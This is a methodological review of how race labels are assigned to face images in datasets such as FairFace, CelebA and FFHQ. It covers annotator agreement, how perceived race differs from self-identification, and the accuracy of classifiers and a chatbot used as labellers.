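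With those advantages, 76% is not impressive. If FairFace's seven groups are about equally large, five-sevenths of the faces belong under "neither", so a worker who always gave that answer would have matched 71% of the labels. Chance agreement between two sets of labels with those shares is about 55%, so kappa is roughly 0.47. The workers separated Black from white faces fairly well, however. A classifier trained mostly on FairFace matched 84% of the same labels, perhaps because it had learned the original workers' habits.

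People agreed somewhat more in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Two annotators labelled 648 images using the seven groups and the "unclear" option, and their kappa was 0.654. If they used the eight answers about equally often, they gave the same answer for about 70% of the images. The kappa would probably have been lower on a random sample. The researchers selected images by the labels their classifier had assigned, which favours people who look typical of a group, and the balanced selection also keeps chance agreement low. The annotators disagreed most over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East or Southeast Asian. They also tended to confuse Black with Latino people, and Middle Eastern with South Asian people.

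*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with computer-generated faces. Its 19 unpaid raters, recruited through personal contacts, each saw 300 faces, 50 from each of six groups. They gave their first impression by pressing one of seven buttons, including "other", and took about three seconds per face. The reference label was the race named in the instruction to the image generator.

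The raters matched the reference label for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of White faces. They called Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and called Latino faces Middle Eastern almost as often as Latino. Wei and colleagues concluded that people can't reliably tell Indian, Middle Eastern and Latino faces apart by sight, and merged the three groups into "Others" for the rest of their study.

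Their experiment can't fully support that conclusion, because a mismatch may come from the generator rather than the rater. Wei and colleagues noticed that two of the generators produced "Indian" faces that closely resembled Latino ones, and a rater who calls such a face Latino is describing it correctly. But the annotators of the LAION images confused some of the same groups in pictures from the web, so the generators probably don't explain every mismatch.

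Agreement on generated faces can also be far higher. In *SynPAIN* (2025), a set of synthetic faces showing pain, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 for race or ethnicity. The coders of the AI-generated videos reached only 0.53, which the researchers attributed to the many figures who looked biracial or ethnically ambiguous. Because the kappa from one set of faces is a poor predictor of the kappa on another, a researcher who labels CelebA or FFHQ needs to measure agreement on those faces.

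Some datasets have no agreement score because only one person labelled them. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) had a single annotator label 16,256 images as Asian, Black, Indian or White. The annotator could also answer "Undetermined", or "Other" for someone outside the four groups. The researchers removed the whole image if any face in it had no definite label.

Moussi and colleagues checked the labels with a program that predicts a face's label from the labels of the most similar faces. They ran it only on the sharpest, least obstructed images, and most of its predictions matched the annotator's labels. This is evidence that the annotator was consistent, but not that a second person would have chosen the same labels, since an annotator who labelled every Lebanese face White would also have produced tidy clusters. Moussi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may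 contain unintended bias and advise users to be cautious.

### Why people see the same face differently

Some of the disagreement comes from cues outside the face. In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) made 16 computer-generated faces, each of which changed from White to Black in 13 steps, and dressed them in either business or janitor's clothes. They asked 34 undergraduates, most of them White, to label each face White or Black as fast as they could. The students were more likely to choose "Black" when the face appeared with janitor's clothes, especially if the face was ambiguous.

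The effect was small, about four percentage points for the most ambiguous faces when converted from the regression results. A second experiment with 21 students replicated it and recorded their mouse movements. Even when students labelled a face in janitor's clothes White, the cursor tended to bend towards "Black" on the way. The students also labelled faces halfway between White and Black as Black 60 to 70% of the time. Freeman and colleagues link this to hypodescent, the tendency to assign people of mixed heritage to the lower-status group.

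Students in both experiments had only two answers to choose from and were told to hurry, which may have made the clothes matter more. But crowd workers are often in a hurry too, and they also have to fit people who look racially ambiguous into fixed categories.

What people know about someone can also influence how they classify that person's race. *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates* compared otherwise similar Americans and found that officials were more likely to record someone as American Indian if the person had died of cirrhosis or chronic liver disease, even when the next of kin did not identify the person that way. Officials were also more likely to record homicide victims as Black. The study cites evidence that survey interviewers become less likely to see a person as white after the person has been to prison, lost a job or fallen into poverty.

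An annotator who sees a cropped photograph of a stranger can judge only from the image, but may recognise a celebrity. WIDER-FAIR's examples include two photographs of Barack Obama, both labelled Black, in which the lighting gives his skin quite different tones. Anyone who recognises Obama knows how Americans usually describe him. CelebA consists entirely of celebrities, so annotators who add race labels to it will sometimes record what they know instead of what they see.

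The image can also affect which label annotators choose. Ma, Koltai and colleagues (2018), in *Race Signaling Features*, describe earlier work in which five features explained nearly 90% of the variation in how typically Black a face looked to raters. Two of them were hair texture and amount of hair, which a tight crop may cut off. Facial expression may also affect the label. *Chicago Face Database*, a paper on photographs of multiracial people, reports that faces raters saw as Black also tended to be rated as angry and threatening. It cites an experiment in which more prejudiced people were more likely to label an ambiguous face Black if it looked hostile.

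Neighbouring faces seem to affect judgements of race less than judgements of skin tone. *Shining a Light on Race* (Brooks, Sturman and Gwinn, 2020) describes an experiment in which the race of the surrounding faces changed how light a central face appeared, but not how typical of its race it looked.

Annotators' own backgrounds probably influence their labels, although the direct evidence is thin. Hill's interviewers judged the darkness of people's skin differently depending on their own race. In *The Development of White-Asian Categorization*, White adults saw a set of faces as slightly more Asian on average than Asian adults did, but the samples were small. *Race categorization in noise* reports that when an image is badly degraded, people are more sensitive to signs of race in faces of another race than in faces of their own. That could affect labels for FairFace's smallest images. *Skin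 and Bones* points out that many older experiments either did not report the observers' race or used mostly White observers, so they can't help answer this question.

The best-balanced experiment on annotators' backgrounds collected ratings of income, competence, status and similar traits, but not race. In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023) recruited 98 people, 14 from each of FairFace's seven groups, and had each of them rate 14 FairFace portraits. The raters' ethnicity alone had no significant effect on their income estimates. The pictured person's ethnicity had a large effect, which varied with the rater's ethnicity, but the researchers did not test which groups rated which others higher or lower. Income is a more subjective label than race, so annotators' backgrounds may affect race labels less. Haliburton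 and colleagues also warn that a diverse group of annotators will not remove stereotypes that most of society shares.

Most of these influences are strongest for ambiguous faces, so they affect some groups' labels more than others'. In research cited by Meyers, Gaither and colleagues (2022), observers' labels matched the self-identification of over 97% of people who identified only as Black or only as White, but just half of those who identified as multiracial.

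### Collecting labels that others can check

At least three people should label each face. If that costs too much, one person can label everything while others relabel a sample, as in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, where a single expert labelled 3,564 people. The sample should be random, because faces chosen for clarity or by a classifier's output will make agreement look higher than it is.

Collecting many more votes on a few hundred faces is also worthwhile. Ma and colleagues obtained at least 30 ratings of every face in their study. With that many, a researcher can find out how often a two-to-one result comes from one careless worker and how often from a face that people see differently.

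The "unclear" option, for faces the annotator can't classify, should be separate from "none of these groups", which means that the list of categories is too short. Deleting the unclear faces can change a dataset's racial make-up if one group's photographs are blurrier or darker than another's. When Maluleke and colleagues ranked 3,000 generated faces by how real they looked to crowd workers, 41% of the least realistic quarter had the label "Cannot Determine", compared with 3% of the most realistic quarter. Annotators should also be able to tick more than one category. Research summarised in *Juror decision-making and biracial targets* found that people take longer to label someone multiracial than to choose one race, so workers paid per face may avoid the option unless the pay allows for the extra time.

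Releasing every vote, with a code number in place of each annotator's name, takes almost no extra work. Later users can then calculate kappa for the groups they care about, find annotators who clicked at random, or count a face as two-thirds White and one-third Latino when they estimate totals. The researchers should also publish the instructions and example photographs, since annotators learn from them how to separate the categories.

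Finally, researchers should ask annotators for their country, age and self-identified race, and publish the totals. Maluleke and colleagues didn't collect this information from their 59 workers, nor did Ma and colleagues from their 355 original raters. Haliburton and colleagues obtained it easily through a recruitment site that lets researchers select participants by background. If researchers also link each annotator's background to their votes, they can repeat an audit using each group's labels separately. Suppose a face recognition system fails 6 percentage points more often on Black faces when Nigerian annotators supply the labels, but 3 points more often when Korean annotators do. The size of the gap then depends heavily on who did the labelling, so the auditor should publish both figures.

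## Checking labels against other datasets and self-identification

Annotators who agree with one another may still disagree with another dataset's annotators, or with the people in the photographs. Suppose every annotator for one dataset calls Ethiopian faces Black, while every annotator for another calls them "other". Both datasets could have a kappa near 1, but a researcher who compared error rates for "Black" faces across the two would be comparing different groups of people.

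To find such problems, researchers have to compare the dataset's labels with outside evidence, such as another dataset's labels or what people say about themselves.

### Whether equal names mean equal categories

The direct test would be to have the annotators of several datasets label the same faces. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu used classifiers instead, because a classifier learns to label faces the way its dataset's annotators did. They trained one on each of four datasets and compared the labels the classifiers gave to the same faces.

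The datasets were FairFace, BFW (Balanced Faces in the Wild), RFW (Racial Faces in the Wild) and LAOFIW, the smallest, with 9,906 faces. All four have Black, White, Asian and South Asian groups, once FairFace's East and Southeast Asian groups are combined. Khan and Fu aligned the faces so the eyes were always in the same place, trained the same type of neural network on 80% of each dataset, and kept the other 20% for testing. The table shows how often each classifier matched the labels.

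| Trained on | BFW faces | FairFace faces | LAOFIW faces | RFW faces | Average on the other three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 64.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 83.0% | 64.4% | 80.9% | 82.0% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 89.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Random guessing among four equally common groups would give 25%, so the datasets' categories clearly overlap a lot. The drop in accuracy on other datasets is harder to interpret. The BFW classifier's accuracy fell the most, but it had few people to learn from, since BFW's 20,000 photographs show only 800. Its 90.3% may also be inflated if photographs of the same person were used for both training and testing.

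Some faces are also harder to label than others. The FairFace classifier did slightly better on RFW than on FairFace itself, and the LAOFIW classifier did better on BFW and RFW than on LAOFIW. The three classifiers trained on other datasets all did worst on FairFace, where they averaged 68%.

Khan and Fu then measured how well the four classifiers agreed with one another on the faces in each category. The average kappa was 0.78 for Black faces, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. Agreement was lowest for the White faces in FairFace (0.44) and highest for the Black faces in RFW (0.90).

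Bad photographs can't explain all of the disagreement. BFW and RFW contain several photographs of each person, so Khan and Fu could check whether the classifiers disagreed about a few pictures of many people or about many pictures of a few people. For someone with 25 photographs, they counted how many of the 100 predictions gave the most common answer. Many people got the same answer almost every time, but every category had a substantial number of people whose race the classifiers kept disagreeing about.

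To see who those people might be, Khan and Fu collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, two from each region the categories are supposed to cover.

| Ethnic group | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

The samples are small, but the standard error of each kappa, roughly calculated, is at most about 0.13, so the gap between Koreans and Filipinos is too large to be a sampling accident. The choice of pictures is a bigger worry, because they came from lists of public figures, ethnic festivals, and from travel photographers, who may prefer people with a striking or typical look.

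The kappas also need careful interpretation. Four classifiers labelling 34 Korean faces give 136 answers. If 135 of them were "Asian", the usual formula would give a kappa of about zero, because chance agreement would be nearly perfect too. Khan and Fu's value of 0.96 suggests that they calculated chance agreement differently, perhaps over a more varied set of faces.

If the chance agreement rate is about one in four, the kappas imply that two classifiers picked at random would have agreed on 97% of the Korean faces, 69% of the Ethiopian ones and 51% of the Balochi ones. They would have agreed on 84% of the faces in the Black category and 71% of those in the White category, a smaller difference than those between the ethnic groups.

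### Conflicting rules or different faces

Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode racial stereotypes. They argue that the classifiers agree about Black faces because all four datasets contain a narrow range of Black people. Most African Americans have West or Central African ancestry, so a classifier trained on many American photographs would recognise Gambians as Black but be unsure about Ethiopians. High agreement between datasets could therefore be a warning sign that they all leave out the same people.

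The explanation fits the Ethiopian and Gambian results well, but the Balochi result less well. Balochistan stretches across Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan, and the four-category scheme has no Middle Eastern group. Even careful annotators with no stereotypes might divide Balochi faces between White and South Asian.

Khan and Fu also argue that the datasets follow conflicting rules, so that annotators for one would label a face differently from annotators for another. But the datasets could instead follow the same rules and contain different faces. Two classifiers trained without any Filipino faces, for example, may label the same Filipino face differently.

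They tried to separate these explanations by splitting each dataset into three parts and training a classifier on each part. If the disagreement came from having too few examples, classifiers trained on a third of the data should have agreed less. On average they agreed more:

| Faces judged | Kappa, classifiers from four datasets | Average kappa, classifiers from parts of one dataset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
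| BFW | 0.673 | 0.716 | 6.4% |
| FairFace | 0.549 | 0.596 | 8.6% |
| LAOFIW | 0.709 | 0.776 | 9.4% |
| RFW | 0.727 | 0.746 | 2.6% |

This is weak evidence for conflicting rules. The gains are small, and the three LAOFIW classifiers agreed less with one another than the four mixed classifiers did on every dataset they classified. The comparison is also uneven because each mixed group included a classifier trained on most of the faces it classified.

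A more basic problem is that random parts of a dataset contain the same kinds of people in the same kinds of photographs. For example, if BFW has no Ethiopians, a random third of it has none either. The split shows that dataset size is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, but it can't show whether the cause is different labeling rules or different faces.

Relabelling the same faces can show whether people apply different rules. Maluleke and colleagues' test of FairFace suggests that they do to some extent, but no published study appears to have relabelled faces from all four datasets. Until one does, a researcher who wants to combine two datasets, or compare results across them, should have one group of annotators relabel a random sample from both.

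### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the four-dataset test, but a few have examined parts of the question. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) looked at how much people with the same label differ in appearance. They used a classifier to score each photograph for how African, Asian, Indian or Caucasian it looked, then averaged the scores for each person. The people with the lowest scores for their own label included some who seemed mislabelled and others who could have belonged to several groups.

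Neto and colleagues then used the scores to choose training data for face recognition. One of their methods finds the group with the lowest average score, removes its lowest-scoring person, and repeats. Models trained on the remaining people were fairer by two measures than models trained after removing the same number of people at random. This supports the idea that people with the same label aren't interchangeable.

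The scores don't necessarily measure how Asian or African someone really is. The classifier learned what is typical from labelled faces, so a low score may mean a wrong label or just an unusual face. Neto and colleagues' pictures show ethnic traits becoming more pronounced as more people are removed. If Khan and Fu are right about stereotypes, this method could make them worse, and Ethiopians might be among the first people removed.

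Other recent results also show that some categories are less reliable than others, though the less reliable categories are not always the same. White was the least consistent category in the four-dataset test, but the raters in Wei and colleagues' study did well on generated White faces. This is probably because an image generator asked for a White person produces a typical one, while the full category is much more varied and includes both Icelanders and Sardinians.

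AI models that label images also disagree. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* collected 16,676 images on which three models all gave different answers, none of which matched the race suggested by the caption. The Latino label had the fewest images (26,809) on which the models and the caption agreed, though that number also depends on how many candidate images the search found.

### How often observers match self-identification

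All of these tests compare one outsider's label with another's. To measure how well labels match identity, researchers need data that contain both, and the largest source is the US census. When nobody in a household responds, a census worker may ask a neighbour, landlord or someone similar to answer for them. In *An outside view*, Porter, Liebler and Noon (2015) found 3.7 million people whose race was reported by such an outsider in one of the 2000 and 2010 censuses and by their own household in the other.

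*Using "Socially Assigned Race" to Probe White Advantages in Health Status* (Jones, Truman and colleagues, 2008) draws on a telephone survey that asked 34,775 Americans their own race and then how others usually classify them. The table shows how often the two answers matched in each study.

| Own or household answer | Outsider gave the same answer (census) | Person says others see them this way (survey) |
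|---|---|---|
| White | 98% | 98% |
| Black | 94% | 96% |
| Asian | 88% | 77% |
| Hispanic | 86% | 63% |
| American Indian | 62% | 36% |

Neither column fully meets a dataset builder's needs. The survey records what people believe others see, and they may be mistaken. The census outsiders knew the person's full name and could use it as a clue to Asian or Hispanic origin. They also seem to have used the neighbourhood, since an American Indian was much more likely to receive a matching answer where many American Indians lived. An annotator looking at a cropped face has neither clue, so the census rates for Asian, Hispanic and American Indian people are probably higher than annotators could achieve.

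Some of the census mismatches aren't mistakes by the outsider, though. Up to ten years passed between the two answers, and people sometimes change how they identify. One person also often answers for the whole household, so the household's answer about someone may not be that person's own.

The sociologists Mary Campbell and Lisa Troyer compared the race young Americans reported for themselves in a national study with the race interviewers recorded for them. Interviewers recorded a different race for 58% of self-identified American Indians, according to *Inconsistency within Expressed and Observed Racial Identifications* (Pirtle and Brown, 2016). *Racial misidentification causes distress* (Medical Xpress, 2006) reported that an earlier version of the research put the figure at just over a third, compared with under 5% for White, Black and Asian participants. The figures may differ because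 the two versions used different methods to classify people who chose several races.

The interviewers often disagreed with respondents' own answers about race, even though they had met the respondents and already heard those answers. But interviewers could choose only one race, while respondents could choose several, so no interviewer's label could fully match an answer such as "American Indian and White."

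Cheng and Powell, two other sociologists, argued that Campbell and Troyer had put too much weight on the young people's answers. Of 436 participants who identified as American Indian in a later round of the study, 80% had not done so in the first.

Pirtle and Brown found that both self-identification and interviewers' labels were unstable for American Indians. Of 873 people who identified as American Indian in at least one of two rounds about seven years apart, 697 did so in only one. Interviewers labeled 242 people American Indian in at least one round, but labeled 161 of them that way in only one. That is 67%, although the paper gives 77%. By comparison, 5.7% of White people and 2.8% of Black people changed how they identified themselves.

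For American Indians, self-identification is the right reference label for identity, but it needs to come with the date it was given. If an annotator's label disagrees with a form filled out ten years ago, a researcher can't assume that the annotator misread the face, or even that the person would give the same answer today.

### Multiracial people in single-label schemes

Match rates are lowest for people with more than one race. In the census data, among people whose households had reported them as both Black and White, outsiders described only 36% as multiracial, even though Porter and colleagues counted any combination of races as a match. The figure was 27% for people reported as Asian and White, and 8% for people reported as American Indian and White.

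Outsiders called 78% of the people with American Indian and White heritage White, but they were more likely to call people with Black and White heritage Black (35%) than White (23%). If annotators do the same, a dataset with one label per face will put most people with part American Indian heritage in the White group and many people with part Black heritage in the Black group. The dataset will then seem to contain fewer people with American Indian heritage than it does.

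Raters often miss mixed heritage even when they can choose a "multiracial" option. The expanded *Chicago Face Database* contains standardised photographs of 88 people who reported mixed heritage. The 499 online raters who viewed them, most of them White Americans, could choose "Biracial or Multiracial", one of four single races, or "Other". On average, only 10% of the raters chose the multiracial option.

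| Raters' answer | Average share |
|---|---|
| Latino | 26% |
| Black | 21% |
| Asian | 21% |
| White | 19% |
| Biracial or multiracial | 10% |
| Other | 3% |

Latino was the most common answer, although most of the 88 people reported some Asian and European ancestry. In other experiments, people also often labeled computer-blended Black and White faces as Hispanic or Middle Eastern. Some of the faces labeled Latino in a dataset such as FairFace may therefore belong to people with no Latin American background who were given that label because they looked ambiguous.

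Even when observers choose "multiracial", they are often wrong. In the census tables, outsiders gave that answer for about 37,700 non-Hispanic people whose households had reported a single race or one of four common combinations. Households had reported a combination for only 27% of them. Much of the error comes from the large number of White people in the data. Outsiders called only 0.5% of them multiracial, but that came to 13,091 people, more than all the correct answers together.

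A face is also a poor guide to how much someone's identity matters to them. In *Detecting biracial identity strength*, Meyers, Gaither and colleagues (2022) photographed people who identified as both Black and White and asked how important their race was to them. Raters could not predict the answers from the photographs. The first of the three experiments had only 33 people and an unreliable questionnaire, so it could have missed a moderate relationship, but the researchers reached the same conclusion overall. They cite earlier research in which raters could make such predictions for Black and Latino people.

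Researchers building a new dataset can avoid these problems by letting people report their own race and choose more than one. Keeping every annotator's vote is a weaker substitute, because a split vote doesn't prove mixed heritage. Annotators might disagree about a Sardinian, for example, for reasons unrelated to the person's parents.

### When a mismatch matters

A mismatch between appearance and identity can be useful for studying discrimination by strangers. Jones and colleagues found that 53% of self-identified American Indians whom others usually saw as White reported excellent or very good health, compared with 32% of those whom others saw as American Indian. After adjustment for age, education and interview language, the difference was about 15 percentage points. Hispanic people seen as White had an advantage of about 9 points over those seen as Hispanic.

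A study that recorded only identity, and not how others saw people, would have averaged these groups together and missed the difference. The survey can't prove that being seen as White improves health, because people whom others see as White may also have higher incomes or live in better neighbourhoods, and some of the groups were small. But the result is what one would expect if the way strangers treat people affects their health.

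A description of a dataset's make-up is more vulnerable to mismatches, because mistakes don't always cancel. Harris, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the impact of perception bias on social contact surveys*, modelled a survey in which people in New Mexico report the race of those they meet. The model assumes that observers always recognise White people. For everyone else, it replaces some correct answers with a guess based on who lives nearby. If a share e of answers are guesses, and a group makes up a share s of the local population, the chance that an observer correctly labels a member of that group is

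1 − e + e × s.

A hypothetical neighbourhood of 1,000 people has 800 White people, 50 American Indians and 150 people from other groups. If observers guess for 30% of the non-White people, they will label an American Indian correctly 71.5% of the time. On average, they will count about 38 American Indians instead of 50, and 848 White people instead of 800. In the full simulation, such errors led a disease model to underestimate infections among non-White people.

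The direction of the error comes partly from the model, which never mislabels a White person. In reality, even rare mistakes about a large group can outnumber the members of a small one. The census outsiders gave 98% of White people a matching label, but the other 2% came to 57,478 people, more than all 45,228 American Indians in the data. Whether a small group looks too large or too small depends on which group the mislabeled people are assigned to. A researcher can correct the totals only by asking a random sample of the people in the dataset how they identify.

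Public records sometimes offer a substitute. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark, uses the race or colour that politicians declared when they registered. These labels are much closer to identity than an annotator's guess, but the paper warns that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what politicians declare. A self-declared label can therefore accurately record what someone put on a form without fully describing how they see themselves.

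Appearance can't establish a particular person's identity, even in groups with high match rates. The rates in the table above start from people's identity, while someone using a labelled photograph has to infer identity from appearance. In the raw counts from Jones and colleagues' survey, 96% of the people who said others saw them as White also identified as White. Of those who said others saw them as American Indian, only 57% identified as American Indian. Labelling everyone in that second group American Indian would therefore be wrong for more than four in ten of them, even if every stranger agreed with the label.

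## Labelling CelebA, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ with a classifier

Labelling CelebA with three annotators per image would take more than 600,000 judgements. A classifier can label it in a few hours, so researchers who need race labels for a large face dataset often use one, commonly the FairFace classifier. Its output, like the labels it was trained on, describes how a face looks to annotators rather than how the person identifies.

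### From photograph to label

The first step is to run a face detector, which finds the face so that the rest of the picture can be cut away. Wei and colleagues used the detector that comes with FairFace and replaced any generated picture in which it found no face. This happened with 0.4% to 6.7% of the pictures, depending on the image generator. For one generator, the rate was 29.1% among pictures of fearful people, probably because many of them had their hands over their faces.

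Rejections can distort a dataset's racial make-up if the detector rejects one group's faces more often than another's. Sattigeri and colleagues checked for this in a set of footballers' photographs. Their detector found no face in 5.3% of them, but they saw no sign that the failures depended on skin tone. FFHQ should have few failures, because its makers had already aligned and cropped the faces automatically.

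The classifier then computes a number z for each category. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Suppose the numbers for a face are 2 for Latino, 1.5 for White, 0.5 for Middle Eastern and −1 for each of FairFace's other four groups. The scores are then 0.49, 0.30, 0.11 and about 0.02 for each of the rest. Latino has the highest score, so it becomes the label.

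The label alone doesn't show how close the result was, so all the scores are worth saving. Adding up scores instead of labels also avoids the distortion that majority votes cause in totals. A hundred faces like this one would add 49 to the Latino total and 30 to the White total, instead of 100 to the Latino total. This works only if the scores are realistic, meaning that annotators would call about half of such faces Latino, which a researcher has to check on hand-labelled faces.

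Filtering out faces with a low top score to improve accuracy can change a dataset's racial composition. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* found that a stricter cut-off increased the proportion of White people, presumably because the classifier gave White faces higher scores.

The label also depends on which categories the classifier can choose from. FairFace comes in a seven-category version and a four-category one (White, Black, Asian and Indian). *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, an economics paper on basketball referees, shows a photograph of a referee that the four-category version scored 0.94 for White. The seven-category version scored the same photograph highest for Latino, at 0.62. The paper only needed to know who was Black, and it counted a person as Black if either version gave that label. This rule misses fewer Black people than either version alone, but it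 wrongly includes more people who are not Black.

### Combining a celebrity's photographs

CelebA has about twenty photographs of each celebrity, which should normally all get the same race label. In 2018, Sattigeri and colleagues labelled the Fitzpatrick skin type by hand in one photograph of each of the 10,177 celebrities and copied the label to that person's other photographs. They merged types I to III into "light" and types IV to VI into "dark".

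Copying labels saved 95% of the work, but one misleading photograph, such as one taken in deep shade, gives the wrong label to about twenty images.

A classifier can label every photograph with almost no extra effort. The researcher can then average the scores for each label over all of a celebrity's pictures and choose the label with the highest average. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are spread evenly across celebrities or concentrated on some of them. If the classifier has an 80% chance of labelling any photograph correctly, and its errors are independent, then most of a person's 20 photographs will have the correct label for 99.7% of celebrities. If it is instead always right about 80% of celebrities and always wrong about the rest, combining photographs leaves the accuracy at 80%.

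Real classifiers probably fall between these extremes. Averaging should remove most mistakes that come from lighting, pose or expression, but not those that come from the face itself. Khan and Fu's test showed that some people get inconsistent labels across many of their photographs. A researcher can list the celebrities in CelebA whose photographs get different labels and ask annotators to look at them. This check will miss any celebrity who gets the same wrong label in every photograph.

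The same averages can apply to CelebA-HQ, since each of its pictures is a processed CelebA photograph. FFHQ doesn't record which pictures show the same person, so each of its labels has to come from a single image.

### How accurate the classifiers are

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, tested three classifiers, FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace, before using one to measure the diversity of generated group pictures. CLIP is an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a written description, and DeepFace is a free software package for analysing faces. The table shows these results alongside those of three other papers. None of the tests used pictures from CelebA, CelebA-HQ or FFHQ.

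| Source | Classifier | Test faces | Scored against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | FairFace | Chicago Face Database | Mostly self-identified race | 90% accuracy |
| Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön | FairFace | 1,832 generated faces | Race named in the prompt | 95.7% accuracy |
| Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön | CLIP | The same faces | Race named in the prompt | 95.3% accuracy |
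| Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön | DeepFace | The same faces | Race named in the prompt | 87.7% accuracy |
| *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* | Its own | Web images on which three AI models agreed | The three models' answer | 87.4% accuracy |
| *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* | Its own | 648 web images | Two annotators | Average kappa 0.638 |
| *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 300 generated images | Two of the researchers | Average kappa 0.715 |

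The 90% on the Chicago Face Database is the only figure in the table that offers much evidence about identity. But the database's standardised portraits are easier to label than snapshots, and Wei and colleagues chose their categories after seeing the results. FairFace had done much worse on Latino and Indian faces. They then merged these two groups into "Others", so labelling an Indian face Latino now counts as correct.

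FairFace did less well when Wei and colleagues tried it on generated faces with different expressions, using the race named in the prompt as the reference label. It labelled 70% of the happy White faces White, 72% of the angry ones and 80% of the disgusted ones. Few of its mistakes were between White and Asian, so it probably labelled most of the misclassified White faces "Others". The generators may have caused some of these errors, since Wei and colleagues noticed that White and Latino faces sometimes looked alike.

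These figures matter for the paper's main finding that generators produce more White faces when prompted for negative emotions and fewer when prompted for happy people. Wei and colleagues argue that the classifier can't be responsible, because it recognised White faces less often when they were happy. But missing more of the happy White faces would help to produce the finding. If 60% of the faces were White in both conditions, FairFace would correctly label 42% of all the happy faces White and 48% of the disgusted ones, and the difference of six percentage points would come entirely from the classifier.

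Several things made Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's test easier. They used two image generators to make pictures of groups in which everyone had the same race and gender, such as three Black women, and kept only the pictures in which a detector found the right number of faces. They used four categories, White, Black, Asian and Indian, and left out Latino and Middle Eastern people because earlier work had found that classifiers often confuse them with other groups. Image generators also tend to produce typical faces. CLIP may also have had an advantage, because both generators use versions of CLIP to interpret the prompt.

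FairFace assigned 2.5% of the faces to categories left out of the test, such as Middle Eastern, and DeepFace assigned 7.5%. If the accuracy figures exclude those faces, FairFace labelled only 93% of all the faces correctly and DeepFace only 81%. The three classifiers' race labels agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94. This is weak evidence that they would agree on ordinary photographs, since any decent classifiers should agree on typical faces.

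The classifier in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* shows how much preselecting faces can affect measured agreement. It matched 87.4% of the labels in its own test set, from which most ambiguous faces had already been removed. Its average kappa with the two human annotators was 0.638, which corresponds to about 68% agreement if all eight possible answers were equally common. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often, so much of the drop reflects how hard the faces were to label.

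The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a classifier is right about 97% of easy faces and 60% of hard ones. On a dataset with 70% easy faces, its accuracy is

0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 60% = 85.9%.

The same classifier will score 97% if the tester removes the hard faces. In Khan and Fu's test, the FairFace-trained classifier averaged 81% on the other three datasets, so a figure in the eighties is a more sensible starting guess for FFHQ than 95%.

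### Asking a chatbot

Some researchers now send each picture to a chatbot that accepts images as well as text. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose one of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other, and to reply with nothing else. This method needs no training images, and a researcher can change the categories by rewriting the prompt. But the reply doesn't include a score for each category, so researchers can't tell whether the choice was close or obvious.

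Gemini agreed with the two researchers slightly less than they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.715 compared with 0.786. The pictures were fairly easy to label because the prompts specified an ID photo with a neutral expression and a clean background. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a cheap model from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but none can match both researchers on pictures the two labelled differently.

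Gemini also tended to label people Hispanic when the researchers saw them as White. Kappa for the Hispanic category was only 0.463, partly because the two researchers often disagreed about it as well. An audit that relies on these labels will probably overcount Hispanic faces and undercount White ones. This bias is less of a problem when comparing image generators, since Gemini labelled the pictures from all of them, but it could still affect the results for some generators more than others.

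A researcher can also use such a model without prompting it, by training a small classifier on the numbers the model uses to represent an image. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*. They tested 41 models on various tasks and found that this method predicted gender and ethnicity with "reasonably high accuracy". The method provides scores, but it needs labelled faces for training and will reproduce any biases in those labels.

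The captioned web images used to train CLIP and chatbots probably include many of the celebrities in CelebA, along with text about them. A label from one of these models may therefore partly reflect what people have written about a celebrity, as well as the face in the photograph.

### The racial make-up of the three datasets

The best estimate for FFHQ still comes from the 1,000 random images that Maluleke and colleagues gave to crowd workers, three per image. For a share p in a random sample of n images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

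1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

| Label | Share of sample | Margin of error (percentage points) | Likely number in all 70,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 69% | ±2.9 | 46,300 to 50,300 |
| Black | 4% | ±1.2 | 1,900 to 3,700 |
| Neither | 27% | ±2.8 | 17,000 to 20,800 |

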